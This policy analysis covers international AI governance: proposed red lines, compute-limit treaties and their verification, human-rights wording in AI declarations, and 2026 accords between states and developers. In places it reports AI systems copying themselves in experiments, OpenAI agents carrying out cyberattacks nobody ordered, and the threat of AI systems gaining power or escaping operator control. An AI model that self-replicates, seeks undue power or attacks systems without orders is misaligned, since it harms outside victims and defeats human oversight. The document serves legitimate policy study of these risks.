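Power-seeking is the hardest to define because ordinary work involves gaining resources. An agent that runs an online shop should make money, and one that manages a data centre should request more computers when it needs them. The Beijing statement forbade AI systems from taking actions to "unduly" increase their power, but rival governments would disagree about which actions that word covers in serious cases.

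Whether AI systems have already crossed a red line on self-replication depends heavily on how the term is defined. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024) that two openly available models, from Meta and Alibaba, created running copies of themselves in 50 and 90 per cent of trials respectively. The models had the software tools they needed and did not have to break into anyone else's computer, pay for a server or avoid detection. If making a copy is enough, thousands of people had already downloaded models that crossed the line by the end of 2024. The experiments did not show a breach of a stricter line that requires the copy to survive outside its operator's control.

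A red line can prohibit a capability or an act. The Beijing scientists wanted no AI system to be *able* to carry out a seriously harmful cyberattack by itself. Existing models can conduct attacks that nobody ordered, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face in July 2026, so a ban on the capability might force companies to withdraw their best products. It would also stop governments from using such models to find flaws in their own networks or to attack other people's networks, as several presumably want to do. A ban on the act would restrict both companies and governments much less. States could agree that no operator may let an agent attack outsiders without an order, and that any operator whose agent does so must stop it and report it.

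Such a ban would apply only after something had gone wrong. But it is the most practical of the four, because a state could define it technically and a victim could produce evidence of a breach. It would also leave deliberate attacks by states to the UN cyber norms, where governments already disagree about the law.

### Two treaties that would limit training

Critics of minimal prohibitions can fairly say that the ones easiest to agree on address the smallest part of the danger. Sullivan did not think anyone was about to give AI control of nuclear weapons. A rule against arming terrorists restrains third parties but leaves governments free to race each other. If the main danger is that a company will train a system that people can't control, a ban on what the system may do comes too late, because the developer will no longer be able to make it comply.

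Scholefield, Martin and Barten, in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), propose a "conditional" treaty that would apply earlier. It would set a threshold of training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Developers could cross the threshold only under close oversight. Auditors would examine the model, the company's protection against theft, and how it makes decisions about risk. An international network of government AI safety institutes would supervise the audits and could order a pause if it found the risks unacceptable.

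The treaty therefore places little burden on a company unless its models fail. It still requires a great deal of governments. China is not in the current network of institutes, and American policy in 2026 is far from allowing an outside body to order a pause. According to GCSP, an executive order that Trump signed in June invites companies to give the government up to 30 days' access to certain models before release, but participation is voluntary and the order rejects licensing.

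*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) proposes a much stricter agreement. It comes from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that believes superintelligence is likely to kill everyone. The United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations. States would have to declare and monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. People could still use existing models that are safe.

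This limit is very low. Outside researchers estimate that OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train, or twenty times the limit. South Korea's rules for high-performance systems start at around 10²⁶, a hundred times the limit, and GCSP recommends a band from 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ as the international reference point for extra scrutiny.

To verify the ban, states would track AI chips from the factory onwards and keep them in registered, monitored facilities. This would apply to any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, whereas the American export rule of November 2026 begins at about 750. Inspectors would check what the chips were doing, intelligence agencies would look for hidden sites, and whistleblowers would have legal protection.

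The limits on chips and on training fit together. In practice an H100 performs very roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, so 16 of them perform 6.4 × 10¹⁵. To reach the ceiling they would need

10²⁴ ÷ (6.4 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 1.6 × 10⁸ seconds,

or about five years. A state that wanted to reach 10²⁴ in six months would have to hide about 160 chips, and one that wanted to reach 10²⁶ in that time would have to hide about 16,000. Inspectors could easily miss a room with 160 chips in it. They would be much more likely to find 16,000, which would draw more than ten megawatts of power. The low ceiling thus provides a margin of safety, because a breach small enough to hide is also a long way from the largest current models.

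Better algorithms would reduce that margin. Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. A hundredfold reduction takes between six and seven halvings, so at that rate, in about four and a half years, 10²⁴ operations would achieve what 10²⁶ achieves today. The proposal therefore also bans research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. That ban would be far harder to check than the limit on chips, since a few people can do such research without a large facility.

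The proposal also allows members, as a last resort, to sabotage or bomb facilities where someone is trying to build superintelligence, even in a state that has not joined. No government could accept that without first settling how great the danger is and who may use force to prevent it, so the agreement is very far from a minimal norm. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for it does not yet exist.

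### Whether narrow rules grow

Defenders of modest rules reply that such rules build the capacity for stronger ones. GCSP argues that states almost never start with a comprehensive system for a new technology, and that the rules for aviation, nuclear safety and disease surveillance all started narrow. Sullivan similarly said in 2024 that governments need to start somewhere.

For example, a fairly weak limit on nuclear tests led the United States and the Soviet Union to develop a way of checking each other, though it took sixteen years. In 1974 they agreed not to test weapons above 150 kilotons, but neither could reliably measure the other's explosions from abroad, and the Americans suspected cheating. In 1988 each country let the other's scientists set up instruments at its test site and measure an explosion there. The two governments then agreed on detailed verification rules, and the treaty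 entered into force in 1990.

The history of nuclear testing also suggests that a partial ban can weaken pressure for a full one. The 1963 treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but allowed them underground. Radioactive fallout had been the main reason for public protest, so much of the pressure disappeared once tests moved underground. Most of the world's roughly 2,000 nuclear tests took place after the treaty. A comprehensive ban did not open for signature until 1996, and it has still not entered into force.

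Supporters of nuclear disarmament saw the same danger in the 2025 resolution on AI in nuclear command. The General Assembly wrote that reducing nuclear risk is no substitute for disarmament, and made its demand apply only until states eliminate the weapons. Zimbabwe (2025) voted in favour but said its support did not license the use of nuclear weapons or threats to use them. Such wording keeps disarmament on record as the goal but does little to make states pursue it.

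A similar replacement could happen with AI. If developers stopped their agents from breaking into other people's computers, the public would hear less about AI accidents while companies kept training more powerful models. Leaders could also point to a statement on human control as proof that they had dealt with the problem. The 2024 agreement has expanded little so far. Two years later, the United States and China had published no joint definition of human control, and China had abstained on a resolution that the United States opposed.

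A prohibition seems more likely to lead to a stronger one if complying with it requires states to learn to measure something. The statement on nuclear decisions requires no inspectors, tests or records, so negotiators of a later treaty would have only its wording to build on. A serious rule against AI help with biological weapons would require governments to know which models their companies were training, to have those models tested, and to check how well the companies protected the weights, all of which a limit on training would also require.

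### The four questions

The table compares the prohibitions in rough order of what they would cost the United States and China.

| | Does each gain? | Free of disputed values? | Is a breach visible? | Loss if a rival cheats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Human control of nuclear use** | Yes | Largely, if it covers only the decision | Hardly at all | Small |
| **No AI help to terrorists with biological or chemical weapons** | Yes | Mostly, apart from open release | Often, because outsiders can test released models | Moderate |
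| **No unordered attacks by AI agents** | Yes | Yes, if defined technically | Partly | Small to moderate |
| **No training above a limit** | Only if the danger is real | No | Partly, with intrusive inspection | Possibly enormous |

The nuclear rule is the easiest to accept, even though a breach of it is the hardest to detect. What a state loses by complying while its rival cheats, shown in the last column, matters more than detection. If Russia secretly let an AI system launch its missiles, everyone would be in greater danger, but the United States would gain nothing from having done the same. Under the biological weapons rule, a state that restrains its companies loses some sales if its rival doesn't restrain its own, and remains exposed to whatever the rival's companies release. It would still be better off with one dangerous model in circulation than with two.

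Under a limit on training, verification has to make up for a lack of trust. In the repeated game described earlier, a state that complied stood to gain 4 units if its rival also complied and to lose 16 if its rival cheated, so it had to be 80 per cent confident that its rival would comply. If the possible loss is *L*, the state needs a confidence of *L*/(*L* + 4). Inspectors who caught a secret training run halfway through might cut the loss to 8, which would lower the required confidence to 67 per cent. If the loss were 4, the state would need to be only 50 per cent confident.

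These numbers are based on the assumption that a government gains by cheating. A government that expects to control superintelligence will see a secret training run as a way to dominate its rival, and will suspect the rival of planning one. But a government that expects to lose control has no reason to cheat, because its own system would be as dangerous to it as the rival's. If both governments expected to lose control, a limit on training would be nearly as easy to keep as the rule on nuclear launch, and each would mainly need to know that the other expected the same. Neither government has said that it expects this, and Trump told the leaders in Shenzhen that the technology was almost entirely positive.

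## Rights and values in AI declarations and treaties

Since 2023, governments have adopted several broad texts on AI, most of which include promises about human rights. Rival states readily accept human-rights wording that requires nothing new of them, but they are more careful when a text is binding or endorses a policy they oppose at home.

### Five texts and who accepted them

| Text | Wording on rights and values | Binding? | Who accepted it |
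|---|---|---|---|
| **Bletchley Declaration**, November 2023 | Three mentions of human rights | No | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China |
| **General Assembly resolution**, March 2024 | A call to stop using AI that cannot comply with human-rights law | No | The whole Assembly, without a vote |
| **Council of Europe convention**, opened September 2024 | A duty to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Yes, on states that ratify it | Ten signatories on the first day, including the United States, Britain and the EU |
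| **Paris statement**, February 2025 | AI should be "human rights based"; gender equality; sustainability | No | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission; China signed, the United States and Britain did not |
| **New Delhi declaration**, February 2026 | No mention of human rights; respect for national sovereignty | No | 87 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund, including the United States, Britain, China and Russia |

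The New Delhi declaration seems to be evidence for leaving values out of an agreement. It is the only one of the five texts that doesn't mention human rights. It has the most signatures of the three summit texts, and the two governments that had declined to sign in Paris returned to sign it.

The General Assembly's resolution *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024) is the best evidence on the other side. It calls on states to "refrain from or cease" using AI systems that cannot operate in compliance with human-rights law, as quoted in IISD's *UNGA Steers Use of Safe, Secure, Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*. This is stronger than anything on rights in the Bletchley or Paris texts. The United States negotiated the resolution for months with more than 120 countries, including Russia, China and Cuba, according to PBS's *The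 UN adopts a resolution backing efforts to ensure artificial intelligence*. The UN's record of the resolution shows that nobody asked for a vote on 21 March.

Adoption without a vote is a weaker form of consent than co-sponsorship, which is more deliberate, because a government that dislikes one clause may let the whole text pass to avoid a quarrel. China was not listed as a sponsor on the UN General Assembly draft of the American resolution, but it had become one by the time of adoption. The resolution had 123 co-sponsors, according to DW's *UN General Assembly adopts first AI resolution* (2024). The United States then supported a Chinese resolution on helping poorer countries build AI capacity, which also passed by consensus, according to ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap*.

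China could endorse the human-rights clause because the resolution does not specify which systems breach human-rights law and creates no body to decide this. The resolution also covers only non-military AI. States can mention a disputed value without settling the dispute, much as they did when they included human rights among the UN's cyber norms.

The signatories of *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) agreed that the protection of human rights "needs to be addressed", along with fairness, privacy, bias and other issues. The declaration did not require any government to change its laws, and it recognised that countries' approaches might differ according to "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks".

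The Paris and New Delhi lists also cast doubt on the idea that rights wording drives states away. Of the 58 countries that signed in Paris, 51 also signed in New Delhi. The other 36 New Delhi signatories, which include Russia, Iran, Cuba and Saudi Arabia, had all let the stronger General Assembly resolution pass less than a year before the Paris summit, so the absence of human rights from the New Delhi text may not be what attracted them. Some may not have signed in Paris because they did not attend the summit or did not have time to approve its statement.

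The Council of Europe's convention is a better test of what binding commitments require of states. The Council is a human-rights organisation of 46 European states, separate from the European Union. Its members drafted the convention with the EU and eleven other countries, including the United States and Japan. Each party must ensure that public authorities use AI consistently with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Parties must also address the risks from private companies, either by applying the convention's principles to them or by taking other measures. The convention does not cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security.

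These exceptions suggest that binding value commitments do reduce support. The United States and several other governments reportedly resisted a strict duty to regulate companies, and the drafters loosened it. The absence of China and Russia is weak evidence of this effect, because neither took part in the drafting, and states that did not take part can join only by invitation once the convention is in force.

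### The American and British refusals in Paris

The United States signed the Council of Europe's convention in September 2024, under Joe Biden. Five months later, under Donald Trump, it declined to sign a non-binding statement with weaker wording on human rights. The change of government explains the refusal better than an objection to the phrase "human rights" would.

Washington gave no immediate reason for not signing, according to a Reuters report by Pineau, Kar-Gupta and MacAskill. Vice President JD Vance told the Paris summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry, and that American AI would stay free of ideological bias. Washington's most likely objections are to other parts of the statement, which the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published in full. Its title referred to "inclusive and sustainable" AI, and Trump had just ordered an end to federal diversity programmes and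 withdrawn from the Paris climate agreement. The statement also mentioned gender equality, supported new UN bodies on AI, and called for "avoiding market concentration" in an industry that American companies lead. The dispute over market concentration is mostly about money, though some of the others are about values.

Britain's complaint was nearly the opposite, since by its own account it wanted a more demanding text. Its government said the statement was not practical enough about global governance, as HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* reported, and did not deal adequately with national security. Britain also denied knowing the American reasons, though it may still have wanted to avoid annoying Trump.

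China signed in Paris, and its state-run newspaper China Daily (2025) reported the phrase "human rights-based" without comment. China therefore accepted the wording and the United States, the other leading AI power, declined it, although Western governments criticise China more often over human rights.

The New Delhi declaration no longer included the human-rights wording, but it is not clear who removed it or why. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a revised draft dated 10 February, already lacked it and was almost identical to the final version. References to gender equality and market concentration were also missing, so it is unclear which omission, if any, mattered to the United States.

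The final text, reproduced in the Embassy of India, Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), does not mention AI safety either. It discusses the security of AI systems in general terms, uses the word "voluntary" ten times, and mostly "takes note" of projects that states are free to ignore. The Bletchley Declaration mentions human rights three times and still says far more than the New Delhi text about dangerous models and how to test them. Leaving out disputed values is evidently not enough to produce a safety rule. Making a text voluntary does not guarantee support either, since neither the United States nor China supported the voluntary A Coruña declaration on military AI in the same month.

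### "People-centred" AI and sovereignty

In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, China called for a "people-centred" approach that increases human well-being, and for every country to have an equal right to develop and use AI. It also asked those who supply AI to other countries to respect those countries' sovereignty and obey their laws, and opposed using AI to interfere in other countries' internal affairs.

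"People-centred" and "human-centric", the term used in the Bletchley and Paris texts, can support different policies despite sounding similar. The Chinese government has long argued that the rights to subsistence and development come first, and that each country should pursue human rights in line with its own conditions. On that view, a government that uses AI to reduce poverty and crime is putting people at the centre even if it also uses AI to censor them. A European court would ask whether the censorship violated an individual's rights, whatever the benefits to everyone else. China can sign a text containing either phrase because neither text specifies who decides whether a use of AI fits the phrase.

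*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025), a report for the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, sets out a similar programme. Most of its contributors work for Chinese companies and institutes, though one of its two leaders is at Cambridge. The report calls for AI governance centred on the UN and guided by "a community with a shared future for humankind", a phrase Xi Jinping often uses. It also criticises export controls as part of a zero-sum mindset that makes cooperation harder. American officials would hardly accept that as a neutral starting point, since they regard the controls as necessary for national security.

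Sovereignty is a contested value. All states accept that they are sovereign, but disagree about what this lets them demand of others. If suppliers must obey local law, an American company that offers a chatbot in China has to censor it. Many governments would consider that an ordinary condition of doing business, while human-rights organisations would call it complicity. The New Delhi signatories promised to work together "while respecting national sovereignty", so their declaration is not free of values. The phrase probably suited the United States as well as China, because Trump's officials have repeatedly rejected international control of AI.

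### Two ideas of a minimum

Bayer (2025), in *A Proposed Scheme for International Diplomacy on AI Governance*, proposes that states start at what she calls "level zero", with an agreement aimed only at preventing an autonomous AI system from causing a global catastrophe. The agreement would not refer to constitutional or human-rights values, because she sees two main divisions among states, between liberal and illiberal government and between serving companies and serving society. These divisions do not coincide, so even allies such as the United States and the EU disagree about AI. A new organisation of governments, companies and researchers would watch the development of very advanced AI, set basic safety requirements and respond if a system got out of control. States could add optional protocols on other subjects later.

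Bayer argues that bodies that don't discuss values cooperate more successfully, and cites the IEEE, an engineers' association that sets technical standards. The example lends the argument some support, but engineers may agree on how wireless devices connect because the subject is uncontroversial and everyone profits from a common standard. They might do no better than diplomats at deciding when to shut down a rival's most powerful AI model.

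Bayer concedes that even her minimum contains value judgements, because it assumes that human life and civilisation are worth more than a company's immediate profit. Few governments would dispute that. Her plan for enforcement is a larger difficulty. Developers usually let other software use their models through an application programming interface (API), and the new organisation would keep a central register of the APIs for the most capable systems. Providers would have to sign a contract containing "basic ethical standards", and could lose access if they broke it. Governments could veto those standards, so drafting the contract would probably reopen the argument about values that she excludes from the treaty. The register would also miss people who download an open model and run it on their own computers.

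In *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation*, Bajgar and Horenovsky (2022) propose instead that every civilian AI system be required, at a minimum, to respect a short list of negative rights, which would almost certainly include life, personal security and property. Negative rights protect people from interference, as the right not to be tortured does, whereas positive rights entitle them to something, such as an education. Bajgar and Horenovsky see no reason why every AI system should have to provide health care or pensions, which are the state's job.

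The case for consensus on rights is that governments may reject human rights as a limit on their own power but still want to restrain machines. Even a dictator does not want an uncontrolled AI system killing people in the street. Governments could also agree on the same list of rights for different religious or political reasons, without accepting each other's. These rights would limit what a system could do in pursuit of its other goals, and they would be general enough to cover situations that a list of technical rules would miss.

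Bajgar and Horenovsky recognise that a list of rights is too abstract for a machine to follow. They therefore define acceptable behaviour as whatever a designated court or similar body would permit. Judges would normally ask which rights are relevant, whether the AI system interferes with them, and whether the interference is justified. The system would learn from past cases to predict how the judges would rule, and drop any plan they would probably reject.

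Rival states would disagree on the last of these questions. Suppose a company's AI moderator deletes a post criticising the government, as the law requires. A Chinese court and the European Court of Human Rights would probably reach different conclusions about whether national security justified the deletion. The designers of an international system would have to choose between them or let each country use its own judges, and the second option would make the common list mean different things in different places. Bajgar and Horenovsky want to begin with rights that already have wide agreement, which would avoid some of these cases. They also set aside military and other security uses, which include most of the ways a government might turn AI against its own citizens.

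The two proposals would treat many accidents alike. If an AI agent shut down a hospital's computers, Bayer's organisation could see a loss of control, while Bajgar and Horenovsky would see a threat to patients' lives. Rivals would find it easier to agree on a technical rule against unauthorised intrusion than on either approach, because they would not have to judge whether the public interest justified the intrusion. Bajgar and Horenovsky's approach works better when a system harms people in a way that no technical rule mentions.

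### The Tragedy of the AI Commons

Both proposals assume that a smaller agreement is easier to reach and keep. *The Tragedy of the AI Commons* (LaCroix and Mohseni, 2021) models mathematically when people follow ethical guidelines for AI that nobody enforces.

The model has a population of 100 individuals, such as researchers, who meet in random groups. Each starts with one unit of wealth and either cooperates, by following a proposed norm, or defects. Cooperating costs a share *c* of that wealth. If enough members of a group cooperate, the group succeeds. If not, there is a probability *r* that every member loses a share *m*. The average payoffs are as follows.

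| | The group succeeds | The group fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperator** | 1 − *c* | 1 − *rm* − *c* |
| **Defector** | 1 | 1 − *rm* |

In any given group a defector does better than a cooperator by *c*. Cooperating therefore pays only if one more cooperator may tip the group from failure to success. If the chance of this is *P*, cooperation is worthwhile when

*P* × *rm* > *c*.

This explains why small groups do better. Suppose half the members must cooperate, each of the others cooperates with probability 1/2, and *rm* is 0.5. In a group of four, one person's choice is decisive if exactly one of the other three cooperates. The probability of that is 3/8, so cooperating brings an average gain of about 0.19. In a group of twenty, exactly nine of the other nineteen must cooperate. The probability of that is about 0.18, so the average gain is about 0.09. If cooperating means giving up 0.1,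 a member comes out ahead in the small group but not in the large one.

LaCroix and Mohseni do not assume that people do this calculation. In their simulations, a randomly chosen individual compares payoffs with another and is more likely to copy the other's behaviour if it earned more. Individuals also occasionally change their behaviour at random. Cooperation spreads more easily when it requires little sacrifice, when groups are small, and when people think that failure is likely and would cause large losses.

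Bayer expects the remoteness of an AI catastrophe to make compromise feel like less of a sacrifice. In the model, though, a lower perceived risk also reduces the benefit of cooperating, so governments that think a catastrophe very unlikely may not cooperate.

The model fits states imperfectly. All its individuals face the same costs and risks, and those who promise to cooperate always do. It includes no punishment and no lasting relationships between particular members. For a rule that works only if both the United States and China keep it, *P* is the chance that the other country complies, and much depends on trust and inspection, which the model leaves out.

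LaCroix and Mohseni also warn that combining many proposals may reduce their chances of being accepted. Their model contains only one norm, so they did not simulate this. They argue that a person who must accept every part of a package cannot be more likely to accept the whole than to accept its least attractive part. If a state had a 90 per cent chance of accepting each of five provisions, and the decisions were independent, it would have a 59 per cent chance of accepting all five.

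Negotiators often combine subjects in one treaty because a state may accept a clause it dislikes to get one it wants. The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea was a package of this kind, and about 170 parties have joined. The United States, a leading naval power, has not, largely because of objections to the rules on deep-seabed mining. Its absence from an agreement on frontier AI would be a much more serious failure.

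LaCroix and Mohseni use UNESCO, the UN's educational and cultural agency, as their practical example, and advise it to start its work on AI ethics with a few modest goals. In November 2021 its members instead adopted, without opposition, a long recommendation covering human rights, gender, the environment and much else. This suggests that adding subjects hardly reduces support when states can ignore the result, though it doesn't refute LaCroix and Mohseni, who doubted mainly that such a document would change behaviour. Their warning about packaging norms together applies more strongly to binding rules, because states would have to carry out each added duty.

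### Whom a minimum without rights protects

The moral objection to leaving rights out is that an agreement may protect governments from each other's AI without protecting citizens from their own government. Accident warnings, shared tests and human control of nuclear weapons mostly protect states from each other. None of them would stop a police force from using AI to identify protesters. Some might even help the police do this, because they also want systems that are reliable and hard to hack. Rulers who accept such a minimum give up little, and the people most at risk from them take no part in the negotiations. Much the same objection applies to the refusal to make human-rights exceptions to state immunity.

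This objection is strong, but it applies to some safety rules more than others. A rule that kept AI from helping terrorists make a biological weapon would protect dissidents as well as officials, and it would serve the right to life by helping to prevent a pandemic. If negotiators insisted on human-rights guarantees and got no agreement, everyone would be at greater risk from such a weapon, and the protesters would still have no more protection from the police.

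A narrow agreement also need not displace existing law. States that have ratified human-rights treaties would still be bound by them, and negotiators could add a clause preserving all other obligations under international law. The clause would not have to mention rights, so negotiators could avoid reopening the dispute over what rights require. It would prevent a government from citing the AI agreement as an excuse for abuse, though it would not improve enforcement of the older treaties. Negotiators should leave out any promise to respect sovereignty beyond what existing law requires, because a government could use it to dismiss criticism of how it treats its citizens.

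Leaving human rights out of AI texts may still do some harm if it becomes a habit, because governments could more easily claim that how human-rights law applies to AI is an open question. When the General Assembly took up its 2024 resolution, ARTICLE 19, a freedom-of-expression organisation, joined other groups in arguing that people benefit when states make clear how that law applies. But states have shown that they will endorse human rights in non-binding resolutions, even with rivals, and they give up almost nothing by doing so. They can continue to do this at the UN while a smaller group negotiates the technical rules separately.

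## Whether developers and states want the same rules

A government that promises to warn its rivals of AI accidents, or to keep AI agents out of foreign computers, needs help from the companies that run the agents, hold the records and choose when to release a model. During 2026 several of these companies asked governments to regulate them. Developers want some common safety rules, but mostly ones that bind their competitors equally and leave the details to the industry. The American government also wants its companies to be careful, but it opposes international control over them.

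### Three texts from autumn 2026

Twenty-two leaders from twenty countries and the European Commission had endorsed the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) by the time Finland and Norway launched it on 21 September. The call asks that companies be required to test models before release, and that they give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. It also asks governments to share reports of serious incidents, and UN members to explore a new institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI passes certain capability thresholds. It does not specify those thresholds.

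Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, said warnings from people in AI companies had prompted the initiative, and he compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The leaders of the United States, China, Britain and France were not on the list of endorsers, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). Most of the companies the call addressed were therefore in countries that had not endorsed it.

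Eight days later, Donald Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes most of it. Each company promises "four layers of controls and audits": internal controls on its models, a team to check that the controls work, an external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that receives the reports.

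The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November, after the French president, Emmanuel Macron, convened about fifty people in person and by video. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) reports that executives from seven companies took part. Ten companies signed. Sabah's *Ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri birleşti! Yapay zekaya karşı 3 kritik hamle* (2026), which relies on the Canadian prime minister's office, lists them as Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. The states that signed were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* adds Japan, which took part in the meeting but is not on the Canadian list.

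| | Leaders' call, 21 September | White House accord, 29 September | Paris call, 9 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who signed** | 22 leaders; no companies | Trump and six American companies | Six states, ten companies and some civil-society organisations |
| **Developers' duties** | Safety protocols; mandatory testing before release; access for independent evaluators | Internal controls; a team to check them; an external auditor; a board committee | Disclosure of known risks; independent evaluation; a way to shut models down |
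| **Governments' duties** | Common standards; shared incident reports; exploring a UN institution | None | Early warnings; secure channels for whistleblowers; clear liability for large-scale harm |
| **Deadline** | None | None | None announced |
| **Sanction** | None | None | None announced |

Only the text that no company signed calls for mandatory testing. This does not prove that companies softened the other two, because leaders whose countries have few frontier developers have little to lose by demanding strict rules.

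The accord's auditor checks only whether a company's controls are "operating as intended". The company decides what its controls are meant to do, so weak controls could pass if they worked as designed. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor and no testing method. The signatories will meet regularly to write the standards themselves. None of the four layers requires a company to tell any government about an accident.

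The Paris call is more useful to other states. It covers tests of the models themselves, including tests for loss of control. The signatories would publish the non-sensitive results in a standard format in a public repository, and they also promise to improve early warnings of serious incidents. But Libnanews (2026) found no timetable or sanctions in the French communiqué. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had nothing against the text but that it would never work without regulators to follow it up.

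OpenAI and Anthropic are the only companies that signed both the accord and the Paris call. Of the accord's other signatories, Google and Meta did not sign the Paris call, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, and neither did xAI or Nvidia. Microsoft signed the Paris call but not the accord. Its chief executive attended the White House meeting without signing, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the Paris talks, but his government did not sign the call. No Chinese company or leader signed any of the three.

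### What developers gain and lose from rules

A company that sells its models in fifty countries would rather pass one safety test than fifty, and it wants competitors to meet the same requirements. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* describes a standards body that would satisfy both wishes, proposed in July 2026 by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. Developers would fund it, the American government would back it, and independent experts would hold most seats on its board. At first, companies would voluntarily submit frontier models for up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, every frontier model, including those made abroad, would have to pass them before its developer could offer it in the United States. The chief executives of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI endorsed the plan within a day.

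Without rules, companies can face sudden government orders, which are much harder to plan around than a predictable 30-day test. In June the Trump administration told Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company took them offline to comply, according to KSAT's *French president urges US to share cutting-edge AI and democracies to cooperate* (2026).

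Developers also need investors and customers to trust them. In its draft prospectus for selling shares, Anthropic set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would delay its share sale until it could make confident decisions about safety. An investor who reads such statements has good reason to want an outside check, since one serious accident could lead governments to shut the business down.

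But developers lose from disclosure, delay and outside access. A published test result may embarrass a company or show competitors what its model can do. During a thirty-day delay, a rival may release a better model. Evaluators with deep access may leak what they learn. Mengesha (2026) argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that companies also resist fixed triggers for action because vagueness leaves them more room to bargain with regulators and respond to competitors.

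In an example with invented numbers, four equally large developers can each take a precaution that costs 3 units. An accident at one company damages trust in all of them, so each company's precaution is worth 1 unit to every developer, including itself. A company that acts alone pays 3 and gains 1, so none of them would do it. If a rule makes all four act, each pays 3 and gains 4, so all of them would accept the rule as long as it bound the others.

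Now suppose a stricter precaution costs each developer that adopts it 6 units and benefits each of the four developers, including the adopter, by 1.2. If all four are bound, each pays 6 and gains only 4.8, so they would all oppose the rule. The public might still be much better off with it. If the mild precaution saves outsiders 10 units per developer and the strict one saves them 20, the strict rule leaves the four developers 8.8 units worse off in total than the mild one but saves everyone else 40 more.

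Mengesha describes the same gap between private and social returns. A company benefits from speed and market share, while the ability to withstand accidents mostly benefits others. So developers who ask for regulation may sincerely want it but still want less than the public needs.

A rule can also favour large companies over small ones. If the mild precaution costs every company 3 units, a start-up with a tenth of a big developer's business pays 3 units to gain about 0.4. Hassabis would exempt start-ups and academic systems, which largely answers this objection. His plan would still be harder on developers who release their weights openly. Many of these developers are Chinese, and Hassabis does not explain how an American body would get them to submit their models.

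### What governments want besides safety

Governments want to avoid AI accidents too, but they also want tax revenue, military strength and a lead over their rivals. The June order to Anthropic served several of these aims. The administration cited national security, and cybersecurity experts did fear that criminals could use Mythos to attack the systems it was meant to protect, according to Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*. But keeping foreigners away from the best models also preserves an American advantage, and other governments could not tell which motive mattered more.

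Macron said it was good that American officials recognised the danger, but called the order a "strictly nationalist" reaction. He also announced more money for France's own AI industry in case cooperation failed. G7 leaders then discussed a scheme that would give "trusted partners" access to American models. This would make the partners safer from hackers but would not help other countries.

A government may also invest in the companies it is supposed to supervise. Shortly before Canada and Cohere signed the Paris call, Canada's prime minister announced that the state would invest 1.6 billion Canadian dollars in Cohere. Canada therefore has a reason to want rules that Cohere can easily meet.

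States seeking a military advantage sometimes want looser rules than AI developers do. In February 2026 the US defence department demanded that Anthropic allow every lawful military use of its models. Anthropic refused to drop its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons, and the department declared the company a risk to its supply chain.

Trump gave the bluntest statement of the American position in Shenzhen in November. According to Interfax-Ukraine, he rejected "globalist" regulation and anything else that might control or restrain AI, though he admitted that there were some bad elements to manage very carefully.

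Taken literally, this would exclude every rule considered so far, but Trump has not acted as though he meant it literally. He had agreed in September to set up a channel with China for AI incidents, and he signed the White House accord the same month. Neither gives an outside body any power over American companies. His government might therefore accept a duty to warn other states or stop a runaway agent, because American officials would carry it out. He would find the UN institution in the September call much harder to accept, since it could set standards and verify that companies meet them.

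Mail & Guardian's *The case for United Nations leadership on AI* (2026) observes that China's government has its own reasons to resist rules that others have written. China has long favoured a larger role for the UN in AI, which makes its absence from the September call harder to explain. The article also notes that most African countries use frontier models without producing any, yet may suffer a disproportionate share of the fraud and cyberattacks. These countries have little revenue or military advantage to lose from strict rules, but they also have the least influence over the companies.

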